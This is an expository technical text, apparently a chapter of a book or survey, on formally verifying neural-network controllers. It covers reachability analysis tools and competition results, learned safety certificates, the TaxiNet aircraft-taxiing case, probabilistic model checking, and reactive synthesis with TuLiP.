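### When the physical model is wrong

A fair objection is that a proof about equations doesn't guarantee that a real car will stop. Suppose the braking car is moving at 10 m/s with exactly 10 metres left, so the invariant just holds. If ice has reduced its braking from 5 m/s² to 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop and will slide 15 metres past m. The model monitor can detect the problem within a tenth of a second, but its fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing.

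Mitsch and Platzer accept this limit. They can only guarantee that the fallback works if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Without such a bound, a monitor gives the earliest possible warning but can't guarantee safety, and it may miss deviations between measurements. If engineers had allowed beforehand for a braking loss of up to 3 m/s² in the model, the car would have started to brake at least 25 metres before m, and the proof would have held on ice too.

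A large margin makes the car slow on dry roads. Fulton and Platzer propose to reduce this slowdown by giving the controller several models and having it drop any that its observations contradict. At every step, the controller may take only actions that are safe in all the remaining models. If a car had one model for dry roads and one for ice, then at 10 m/s it would accelerate only with at least 27 metres left, until its own motion ruled out ice. This works only if one of the models is accurate.

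If none of them is, no proof applies, and Justified Speculative Control lets the learner take any action. A refined version rewards the learner for returning the system to behaviour that the model predicts, and in experiments it did so quickly. These results are encouraging but do not guarantee recovery, so for a car it may be wiser to keep braking as the default.

Faulty sensors are harder to catch, because a model monitor only compares measurements with one another. If a camera places the stopping point 2 metres too far away, the measured distance and speed still change as the equations predict. Both monitors accept every step, and the car can stop 2 metres past m. Ruling this out would require verifying the camera's estimates as well.

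## Computing every state a neural controller can reach: CORA and NNV

**Reachability analysis** starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach over the next few seconds. If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long. Proving a controller safe for all time in KeYmaera X requires someone to find an invariant. Reachability analysis doesn't need one, but it usually covers only a limited time. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, apply this method to neural controllers. Both tools can also check a network on its own, as they did in VNN-COMP.

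### One control period at a time

Suppose a cart on a rail is x metres from a wall, and x must never fall below 0. Every half second, a network reads x and sets the cart's velocity to

u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x),

which is simply −x. The velocity then stays constant until the next reading. At the start, the cart is between 1 and 2 metres from the wall.

The tool first bounds the network's output over all the starting positions, which gives velocities from −2 to −1. It then uses the differential equation x′ = u to compute where the cart can be after one control period. The lowest possible position comes from the nearest start and the fastest approach, 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the highest comes from the farthest start and the slowest approach, 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. During the period, the cart stays between 0 and 2. The first half second is therefore safe, and the range from 0 to 1.5 becomes the starting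 set for the next period.

In the second period, the velocity lies between −1.5 and 0, so the position is then between −0.75 and 1.5. This range overlaps the unsafe set, so the tool has to return "unknown". The real cart never reaches the wall, because it covers only half the remaining distance in each period. After two periods it is between 0.25 and 0.5 metres from the wall. The computed range is too wide because it includes a cart that starts at 1 metre and approaches at 2 metres per second, although the network commands that speed only at 2 metres.

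Each period starts from the previous period's over-approximation, so these errors accumulate. A tool can reduce them by splitting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one, or by describing the set with a shape that preserves how the variables depend on each other.

### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

A **box** gives each variable its own range, as in the cart example, and it can grow even when the real set doesn't. Suppose the physics turns a square of states by 45° in every period. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. If the tool replaces the set with a new box after every turn, the width grows by a factor of √2 per turn. After eight turns the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

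A **zonotope** consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, g₂ and so on, called generators. It contains every point of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, with each e between −1 and 1.

A square has two generators, one horizontal and one vertical. The tool turns the square exactly by turning both generators, so the set is no larger after eight turns than at the start. Zonotopes also solve the cart problem. The starting positions are 1.5 + 0.5e and the velocities are −1.5 − 0.5e, with the same e in both. After half a second the position is 0.75 + 0.25e, which is exactly the true range from 0.5 to 1.

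An undecided ReLU bends the set, and a zonotope can't represent the bent set exactly. If a ReLU's input is e, which ranges from −1 to 1, a zonotope can enclose its output as 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is a new coefficient. This enclosure is sound, but it includes outputs down to −0.5, and a ReLU's output is never negative. CORA uses **polynomial zonotopes**, which also allow powers and products of the coefficients. For example, they can represent the curve of points (e, e²) exactly, while an ordinary zonotope can only enclose it.

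A **star set** also has a centre and a list of arrows, but arbitrary linear inequalities limit the coefficients, which lets a verifier split the set exactly at a ReLU. One star covers e from 0 to 1, where the output is e, and the other covers e from −1 to 0, where the output is 0. NNV uses star sets and, as Ladner and colleagues describe, can compute either the exact set or a looser one. The exact method can double the number of stars at every undecided ReLU, but if the specification is false, it can return the complete set of violating inputs. For networks too large for either method, NNV has a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

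A **Taylor model** is a polynomial plus a range for the error. For example, when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x is within 0.0003 of x − x³/6. Taylor models suit the physics because a tool can write the state after t seconds as a polynomial in t and the starting state. JuliaReach, a suite written in Julia, uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds from α,β-CROWN.

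### Five seconds of cruise control

The adaptive cruise control benchmark models a car with a neural controller following another car. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, so the state has six variables. As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the equations, each car's acceleration changes at the rate

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration. The car therefore responds to a command with a short delay, and air resistance slows it slightly. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 units. Every tenth of a second it reads the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and outputs c.

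At the start, the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart. The car in front is travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and the controlled car at 30 to 30.2. The car in front then brakes with a command of −2. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, the distance must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4v,

where v is the controlled car's speed. At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 52 metres.

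All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this for every combination of starting positions and speeds in the given ranges. The proof took 0.12 seconds with immrax (from the Georgia Institute of Technology), 0.5 with JuliaReach, 2.9 with CROWN-Reach and 3.2 with CORA.

This result is still weak evidence that the controller is good. A controller that always commanded zero acceleration would also pass, because the cars would still be about 67 metres apart after 5 seconds in the worst case. If the car in front kept braking, that controller would break the distance rule in just under 7 seconds and cause a crash after about 10. A longer time limit would test the controller better, but the over-approximation would also have more time to grow.

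### ARCH-COMP in 2025 and 2026

The cruise control problem belongs to ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural controllers had 12 benchmarks in 2025, and Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe results from CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The organisers kept the same benchmarks in 2026, but NNV didn't take part. Some of the 2026 results were:

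| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
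| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | proved for a smaller start set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The double pendulum results look odd because the "more robust" controller had to meet tighter limits. A simulated run can't strictly prove a violation, because simulation only approximates the differential equation. CORA therefore repeats any failing run with reachability analysis before reporting a counterexample.

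Splitting the starting set can make a proof possible, but it adds computing time. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain starting values to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for the pole on a cart is similarly limited. It covers 40% of the starting range for each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the volume.

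The navigation results show how much the training method can speed up verification. The robust controller's developers updated its weights using whole sets of states, much as certified training does for image classifiers. CORA proved this controller safe about 180 times as fast as it did the one with standard training.

Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must slow down as it gets closer to its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, the only nonlinear one among the benchmarks. The set of starting states probably adds to the difficulty, because the fastest states nearest the target are already within 2% of the speed limit, which leaves almost no room for over-approximation. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the rule when the range of starting speeds was halved.

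These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers in VNN-COMP. None has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The problem is difficult because the network and the physics interact repeatedly. The controller that balances the pole makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 control periods in which errors can accumulate.

### What the times can be compared with

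Sasaki and colleagues say that the competition isn't meant to rank the tools. According to the abstracts in *ARCH25*, the proceedings of the 2025 workshop, several other categories don't rank theirs either, because the problems are so diverse. All the tools for neural controllers run on the same server, which makes their times comparable in that respect. But the teams choose settings for each benchmark, use different programming languages and can skip problems that don't suit their tool. A time of 3 seconds was therefore achieved by experts who already knew the problem, and a newcomer with a different controller might need much longer.

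The tools don't always analyse the same system, either. Most of them assume that the controller reads the state at fixed intervals, as the benchmarks require, but immrax can only handle a controller that reacts continuously. This difference alone changes the result for a single pendulum with the same network and specification. The other three tools proved the pendulum safe with readings at fixed intervals. Under continuous control, it violates the specification because from one corner of the starting set it doesn't reach the required range of angles in time.

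The aircraft benchmark, a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu, shows a more serious gap. Its specification requires the aircraft to avoid a near-collision whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead tested two fixed strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach tested only the first. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, all three tools prove the first strategy safe, but the second leads to a violation. The specification is therefore false in this case, even though each tool's results include a "proved". At 19.5 feet per second both strategies are safe, but the results don't cover a pilot who mixes them.

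Comparisons between years are easier because the benchmarks and hardware stayed the same. The four returning tools settled essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was speed. After its Taylor-model code was rewritten, JuliaReach took 14 minutes on the "less robust" double pendulum controller, down from 40.

### Learning a certificate for all time

Another approach is to train a second neural network as a certificate of safety or stability. A **Lyapunov function** V assigns each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls along every run within a suitable region, the system can't leave the region and keeps moving towards the target. A **barrier certificate** B separates safe from unsafe states. It is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe one, and no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. The states with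 B ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant like the ones used in KeYmaera X proofs, but learned by a computer.

For the cart, V(x) = |x| works. In one period the cart moves from x to x/2, so V halves. The same calculation covers every later period, because the cart stays in the region where it applies.

Training doesn't guarantee that the condition holds at every state, so a neural network verifier has to check it. The user combines the controller, the certificate and a model of the physics into one large network. The verifier then searches the region for a state that violates the condition. It only has to consider one step, so errors don't accumulate over time, but the region is usually much larger than the starting sets in ARCH-COMP.

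VNN-COMP has two benchmarks of this type. In cersyve, the region is the entire bounded state space of a control task with two to six variables. The verifier must show that the certified states satisfy the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the certified states. Each task comes with a certificate from initial training and a fine-tuned version. In the 2026 results reported by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each settled all 12 cases, with 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples. CORA found 5 proofs and all 6 counterexamples, while NNV found 1 proof and 4 counterexamples. Fine-tuning may have repaired every faulty certificate, which would explain the even split, but the totals don't show which versions passed.

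The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 cases covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any case, although the combined network has only 275 parameters.

These 68 proofs don't yet show that the quadrotor is stable. The rings were chosen at random, and a full proof needs rings that cover the whole region without gaps. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a guarantee for the real equations would need a proved bound on the approximation error.

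### A time limit or no time limit

Each of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks covers a limited period of the system's operation, from 0.4 seconds for one of the double pendulums to 40 seconds for docking. This is enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as parking or reaching a goal. Some specifications set a deadline, and a barrier certificate can't show that the system meets it, since a system that never moves can stay safe forever. A cruise control may run for hours, so a proof covering 5 seconds is too short unless it also shows that the car ends in a state from which it can safely continue.

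Reachability analysis can sometimes show that. If the cart starts between 0 and 2 metres from the wall, it is between 0 and 1 metre away after one period. The new set lies inside the old one, so the same argument applies to the next period and to every one after it. The over-approximation must be tight enough for the computed set to fit inside the earlier one, which is harder with a complicated system.

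A third approach divides the states into finitely many pieces. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) does this for a robot that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The method works out which pieces the robot might move to in one step from each piece. It marks the pieces that contain obstacles as unsafe, then adds every piece from which the robot might enter an unsafe one, and repeats this until nothing changes. A robot that starts in any remaining piece will never hit an obstacle.

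The guarantee assumes that the robot moves in discrete steps according to linear equations and that the LiDAR always faces the same way. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of laser beams and obstacle corners, so Sun and colleagues group pieces together to reduce computation. The method depends on dividing the floor into areas in which every laser reading is a linear function of the robot's position, and no comparably simple formula exists for the pixels of a camera image.

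## A camera network that steers an aircraft: TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the wing takes a picture, from which TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) give two safety requirements from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never point more than 35° away from it. TaxiNet's designers scaled its outputs to these limits, so its estimates stay within them even when the aircraft has left the taxiway.

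A tool can compute reachable sets for a cruise control that reads distance and speed directly. For TaxiNet, it would also need the set of all pictures the camera might take at each position and angle. Nobody can write that set down, because it depends on the light, the weather, shadows, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. The boxes of pixel values that define local robustness don't represent changes like these.

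Researchers have therefore replaced the missing set with something they can analyse: a flight simulator, an image generator, a table of error rates, or an assumption about the readings.

### Searching a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran Boeing's system in the X-Plane flight simulator and searched for failures with VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley.

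VerifAI searches over descriptions of scenes rather than pixels. The user lists the features that may vary, such as the position and colour of each object, often in a language called Scenic (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). VerifAI chooses values for them, the simulator runs the whole closed loop, and a monitor scores the run against the specification. For the 8-metre limit, the score could be the number of metres to spare. A run in which the aircraft strays 3 metres from the line would score 5, and one in which it strays 9 metres would score −1 and count as a counterexample. Some search methods use earlier scores to choose the next scene, so they concentrate on near misses. Others, such as random sampling, ignore the scores.

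VerifAI collects the counterexamples in a table with one column per feature, which helps engineers find what the failures have in common. In one example from Dreossi and colleagues, a self-driving car crashed because its network missed traffic cones when the car behind them was orange.

Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's system and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. They sorted the counterexamples by type of failure, confirmed the causes with further tests and used their findings to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several types of failure and improved the overall performance of the closed loop.

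This is falsification, so it can't prove the system safe. A counterexample shows that the system fails in the simulator, though the real aircraft may behave differently. Random sampling that finds no failures supports a statistical claim. For example, 1,000 random runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for the mix of scenes that the user described, so the figure wouldn't apply to fog if the description left it out.

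### An image generator in place of the camera

An image generator can stand in for the camera, as in the VNN-COMP benchmark with generated road views. Ladner and colleagues describe one from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Sydney Katz and colleagues (a different Katz from the developer of Reluplex). The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers that control everything else that varies between pictures. The generator and the steering network together form a single network with four inputs. The pictures the generator can produce at a given position, as the latent numbers vary, serve as the missing set of pictures for that position.

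A network verifier can then bound the steering command for a small range of positions and headings. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), earlier work on the taxiing problem divided the starting states into 16,384 cells (128 × 128) and verified the joined system with standard tools. VNN-COMP 2026 included a related benchmark in which verifiers check whether the joined network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear model. If it does, a reachability tool can use the linear model and the margin instead of the network.

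As with the road views, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore class this approach among those that give no guarantee for the real system. The generator's two latent numbers are unlikely to capture every combination of shadow, rain and worn paint. If the generator was trained only on pictures of dry taxiways, the proof wouldn't cover wet ones, and the verifier's output wouldn't show the gap.

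*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tests the generator by giving generated and held-out pictures to the same perception network and comparing the median and middle half of its estimates. Close agreement is encouraging, but the unusual pictures most likely to cause an accident may produce estimates outside the middle half.

### A table of error rates

**Probabilistic model checking** computes the probability that a property holds in a model whose steps have given probabilities. PRISM is a widely used tool for this. In the simplest type of model, a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

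Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway after two wrong readings in a row, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, two given consecutive readings are both wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If whatever makes one reading wrong always makes the next one wrong too, the probability is 0.05, 20 times as high.

Assuming independence can also make a system look less safe. In 100 independent readings, the probability of getting at least two wrong readings in a row is 21%. If a single cause made either all 100 readings wrong or none of them, that probability would be 5%. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often the aircraft leaves the runway.

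An earlier paper from the same group, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), shows how to measure TaxiNet's error rates. The researchers divided positions and headings into zones, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test pictures and counted how often it reported each zone for each true zone. They used these proportions as the probabilities in the model. The method works for a network of any size because it doesn't require analysing the network's weights.

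Păsăreanu and colleagues print one set of rates for a model with three positions, separated at 2.7 metres either side of the line, and three headings, separated at about 12°:

| True state | Read as left | Read as centre or straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Position: centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Position: right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Heading: left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
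| Heading: straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading: right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In this model, an aircraft in the centre that points straight ahead can fail only after two wrong commands. The first moves it into an outer zone and points it outwards. Any command except a turn back then takes it off the taxiway or past 35°. With the rates in the table, the first reading causes an unnecessary right turn with probability 29.4%, mostly because TaxiNet reads a straight heading as left. The next reading fails to correct the turn with probability 25.7%, so the probability of failing this way is the product, 7.6%. Failures that start with an unnecessary left turn raise the total to 7.7%. PRISM can do similar calculations for much longer runs.

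A failure rate of 7.7% in two steps would be disastrous, but it is partly due to the coarse model, in which a single turn moves the aircraft a whole zone. PRISM calculates the model's failure rate exactly, apart from rounding. Applying that rate to the real aircraft is a statistical claim, which holds only if the test pictures are representative and the chance of each reading depends only on the aircraft's current zone.

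### Allowing for uncertain error rates

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why measured error rates can make an unsafe system look safe. First, the rates are estimated from a limited number of pictures. If a network misreads 50 out of 1,000 pictures, the best estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. Second, the error rate can vary within a zone. An aircraft exactly on the centre line and one 2.6 metres away are in the same zone, but the network may misread one position much more often than the other.

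Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with an interval that allows for both problems, and the model checker then assumes the worst values. In the example with two wrong readings, an upper limit of 6.5% on the error rate raises the failure probability from 0.0025 to 0.0042. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting model doesn't overstate safety. When they tested the method on a car's emergency brakes, it was conservative in practice, unlike simpler methods. But wider intervals don't solve the problem of correlated errors. If a shadow makes the second error certain, the probability of that error is 100%, which is still outside an interval that ends at 6.5%.

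The intervals also describe only the conditions in which the data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a validation step, which uses new data from where the system will operate to estimate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The resulting guarantee has two levels, for example 70% confidence that the system is safe in at least 90% of runs.

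Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that steers towards a waypoint. Confidence in the model was between 65% and 78% when conditions hadn't changed. It fell to 0 in ten altered environments, where the vehicle's success rate had dropped from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether the model still applied. An operator would most need the check in those cases, since a drop to a 50% success rate is obvious without it. The overall confidence figure is also a median over all states, so the model could fit poorly in almost half of them.

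In the same task, halving the width of the zones raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet gave the correct heading zone for 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got both position and heading right for 964 bright pictures, and got the position right but misread the heading as left for 44. For the dark pictures, it got both right for 499 and made the same heading error for 621.

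They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting and computed the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps. In each case, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
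| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model gives a risk about ten times as high as the bright model's and slightly more than half as high as the dark model's. The pooled figure alone does not show that the aircraft is much safer in good light.

The method analyses each kind of period once and combines the results. For example, suppose a system that starts a period in state A has a 0.2 probability of failing during it, a 0.6 probability of ending it in A and a 0.2 probability of ending it in state B. If it starts a period in B, it fails with probability 0.1. Starting from A, the probability of failure over two periods is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

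Watson and colleagues also derived a bound that doesn't require knowing the order of the periods in advance. If every period preserves a suitable condition on the starting state and fails with probability at most ε, then k periods fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright periods they proved this with ε = 1%, which gives at most 9.6% over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods they used ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 84% after five periods, too high to be useful.

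Like the pooled model, each of these models assumes that the probabilities of TaxiNet's readings depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's zone. The method can't give a figure for rain or snow without a separate set of pictures for each. Watson and colleagues also warn against taking the percentages too literally, because their models greatly simplify the real system.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

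A proof can also leave out the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and first checked that the aircraft stays safe if every reading is correct. They then let the readings take any value and computed the **weakest assumption**, which rules out only the sequences of readings that could lead to a safety violation. The closed loop is guaranteed to be safe if and only if the perception system satisfies this assumption.

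The algorithm starts from the error states and works backwards. If the aircraft's motion can lead from a state to an error regardless of the next reading, it treats that state as an error too. It then removes every reading that leads to an error, and the remaining sequences of readings form the assumption.

For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and pointing right, three of the nine possible readings are safe: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". Only the first is correct, but all three make the controller turn left. TaxiNet can therefore satisfy the assumption without being perfectly accurate. The industrial partner uses rules like this one to help work out requirements for the network.

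With three position zones, the assumption has 7 states and takes less than a tenth of a second to compute, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states. With 101 zones, the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute, while the model has 92,709 states.

Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption would again require the set of all pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the assumption as a monitor while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft's true position isn't available then, so they compute a stricter version that uses only the readings. If the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and a reading triggers a right turn, the next reading must trigger a left turn. Otherwise, the monitor aborts the run.

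PRISM confirmed that the model with this monitor never violates either safety requirement. But with the error rates in the table above, the monitor would abort 7.7% of runs at the second reading. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested two versions of TaxiNet. The probability of an abort approached 100% for both as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. The aircraft therefore needs a safe way to stop after an abort.

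The guarantee is proved and doesn't depend on how often TaxiNet is wrong. In poor light the monitor may abort more often, but the guarantee still holds if the aircraft moves as the model predicts. The monitor relies heavily on that condition because it computes the aircraft's position from the commands alone. It can do this because, in the model, the starting position is known and every command has exactly one result. On a wet taxiway, the tyres may slip and leave the aircraft in a different zone from the one the monitor computed. A model that allowed for slipping would need a stricter assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that for some systems no assumption about the readings alone is enough to guarantee safety.

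## Generating a planner from its requirements: TuLiP

**Reactive synthesis** computes a planner directly from a temporal-logic specification, so nobody has to write the planner by hand and check it afterwards. The resulting planner meets the specification for any environment behavior that satisfies the stated assumptions. *TuLiP* (Temporal Logic Planning) is a Python toolbox for reactive synthesis (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues, 2011).

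Hand-written planners tend to become hard to check. According to the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a simple decision-maker for a self-driving car needs fewer than five states. After its developers handle the special cases found in testing, it may consist of three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each. Together, these machines have over 8,000 combined states, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe them as almost impossible to analyse or debug.

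### A game against the environment

TuLiP treats planning as a two-player game. At each step, the environment first sets everything the system can't control, such as obstacles, signals and hardware failures, and then the system makes its move. A strategy gives the system a move for every situation, and the specification is **realizable** if some strategy satisfies it against every environment that the assumptions allow.

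For temporal logic as a whole, solving this game can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. TuLiP therefore accepts only a fragment called **GR(1)**, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", as before, a GR(1) specification has the form

(start ∧ G e ∧ GF f₁ ∧ GF f₂ ∧ …) ⇒ (G s ∧ GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂ ∧ …).

The left side contains the assumptions that the run begins in a permitted state, the environment always obeys the rule e, and each fᵢ is true infinitely often. The right side contains the guarantees that the system always obeys the rule s and reaches each goal gᵢ infinitely often. The system must meet these guarantees if the assumptions hold.

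### Six cells and a signal

Caltech's *EECI 2020* (2020), a course on the toolbox, includes a robot that moves between six cells. In the version worked here, cells 0, 1 and 2 form the bottom row and cells 3, 4 and 5 the row above. At each step the robot stays put or moves to a cell that shares an edge with its own. Cell 0 is its home and cell 5 is a parking lot. The environment controls a signal, "park", which is off at the start. The robot must return home again and again, and must go to the lot whenever the signal comes:

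GF home, and G(park ⇒ F lot).

The second requirement doesn't have the GR(1) form, but adding a variable, "pending", fixes this. It turns on when the signal comes and turns off when the robot is in the lot. The requirement then becomes GF ¬pending, because a request stays pending forever only if the robot never answers it. The game has at most 24 states, since there are six cells, the signal is on or off, and a request is pending or not.

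The solver takes each goal in turn and starts with the states in which it already holds. In every round it adds the states from which the robot has a move into the current set, whatever the signal does next:

| Round | Added for "home" | Added for "no request pending" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | cell 0 | every state with no request pending |
| 1 | cells 1 and 3 | cells 2 and 4, request pending |
| 2 | cells 2 and 4 | cells 1 and 3, request pending |
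| 3 | cell 5 | cell 0, request pending |
| 4 | nothing | nothing |

A set that no longer changes is a **fixed point**. The solver must also check that reaching one goal never makes the other unreachable. Here both sets contain every state, so the specification is realizable from any state.

The rounds also provide the strategy, because the robot can always move to a state from an earlier round. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes how the solver in TuLiP builds the controller from the intermediate results of its calculation. If a request is pending when the robot is at home, the robot goes through cells 1 and 2 to cell 5 and then returns. If none is pending, the second goal already holds and the robot can stay at home. TuLiP can export the strategy as a Python class that reads "park" at each step and returns the next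 move, as TuLiP's *Code generation and exporting of controllers* shows.

The same specification also permits a robot that shuttles between home and the lot forever, ignoring the signal. A user who objects to the shuttling has to add a requirement, for example that the robot enters the lot only when a request is pending.

So far the robot has needed no assumptions. Suppose it must also stay out of its home while the signal is on:

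G(park ⇒ ¬home).

The first round of the "home" calculation now adds nothing, because the environment can turn the signal on just before the robot enters from cell 1 or 3. Home also stops being a winning state, because the environment can drive the robot away and leave the signal on permanently. No winning states remain, so the specification is unrealizable.

The assumption GF ¬park makes the specification realizable again. The robot waits in cell 1 until the park signal turns off. If the signal stays on forever, the environment has violated the assumption, so the robot has not violated the specification.

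To allow for this kind of waiting, the solver needs three nested loops. Each loop either only adds states or only removes them, so with N states it stops after at most N rounds. The whole calculation therefore takes at most about N³ rounds for each pair of a recurring assumption and a goal. But N doubles with every added yes/no variable. If each of the six cells might contain an obstacle, the game would grow from 24 states to 1,536.

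### From cells to continuous motion

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so TuLiP first has to turn its motion into a finite game. It divides the space into cells so that facts like "home" or "lot" are either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. It then works out which cells the robot can reliably drive between. It allows a transition from one cell to another only if, from every point in the first, some sequence of commands takes the robot into the second despite any disturbance within the stated limits.

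Suppose cells are 1 metre wide, the robot can move at up to 1 metre per second, and wind can push it back at up to 0.1 metres per second. From the far edge of a cell, the robot may take 1.11 seconds to reach the next one. The transition between the two cells exists if the planner allows two seconds per move, but not if it allows one. If the robot can reach the next cell in time from only part of a cell, that cell has to be split, which adds states to the game.

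The 2011 version of TuLiP handled linear equations of motion with bounded disturbances. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues compare it with LTLMoP, which also uses GR(1) and an adversarial environment but covers only robots that can move in any direction on a plane. Two other tools, LTLCon and conPAS2, accept any linear temporal logic formula, but their planners are correct only for an environment that is fixed and known in advance. Slugs, another GR(1) tool, solves only the discrete game, so its users must supply the link to continuous motion.

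### Planning a short distance ahead

With obstacles, even a straight road can have too many states for this method. *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010) considers a two-lane road of L segments, where each lane of each segment can contain an obstacle. Dividing the road finely enough for the car's limited control gives 242 × L car positions. The obstacles can be arranged in 2²ᴸ ways, so a road with L = 30 has about 8 × 10²¹ states.

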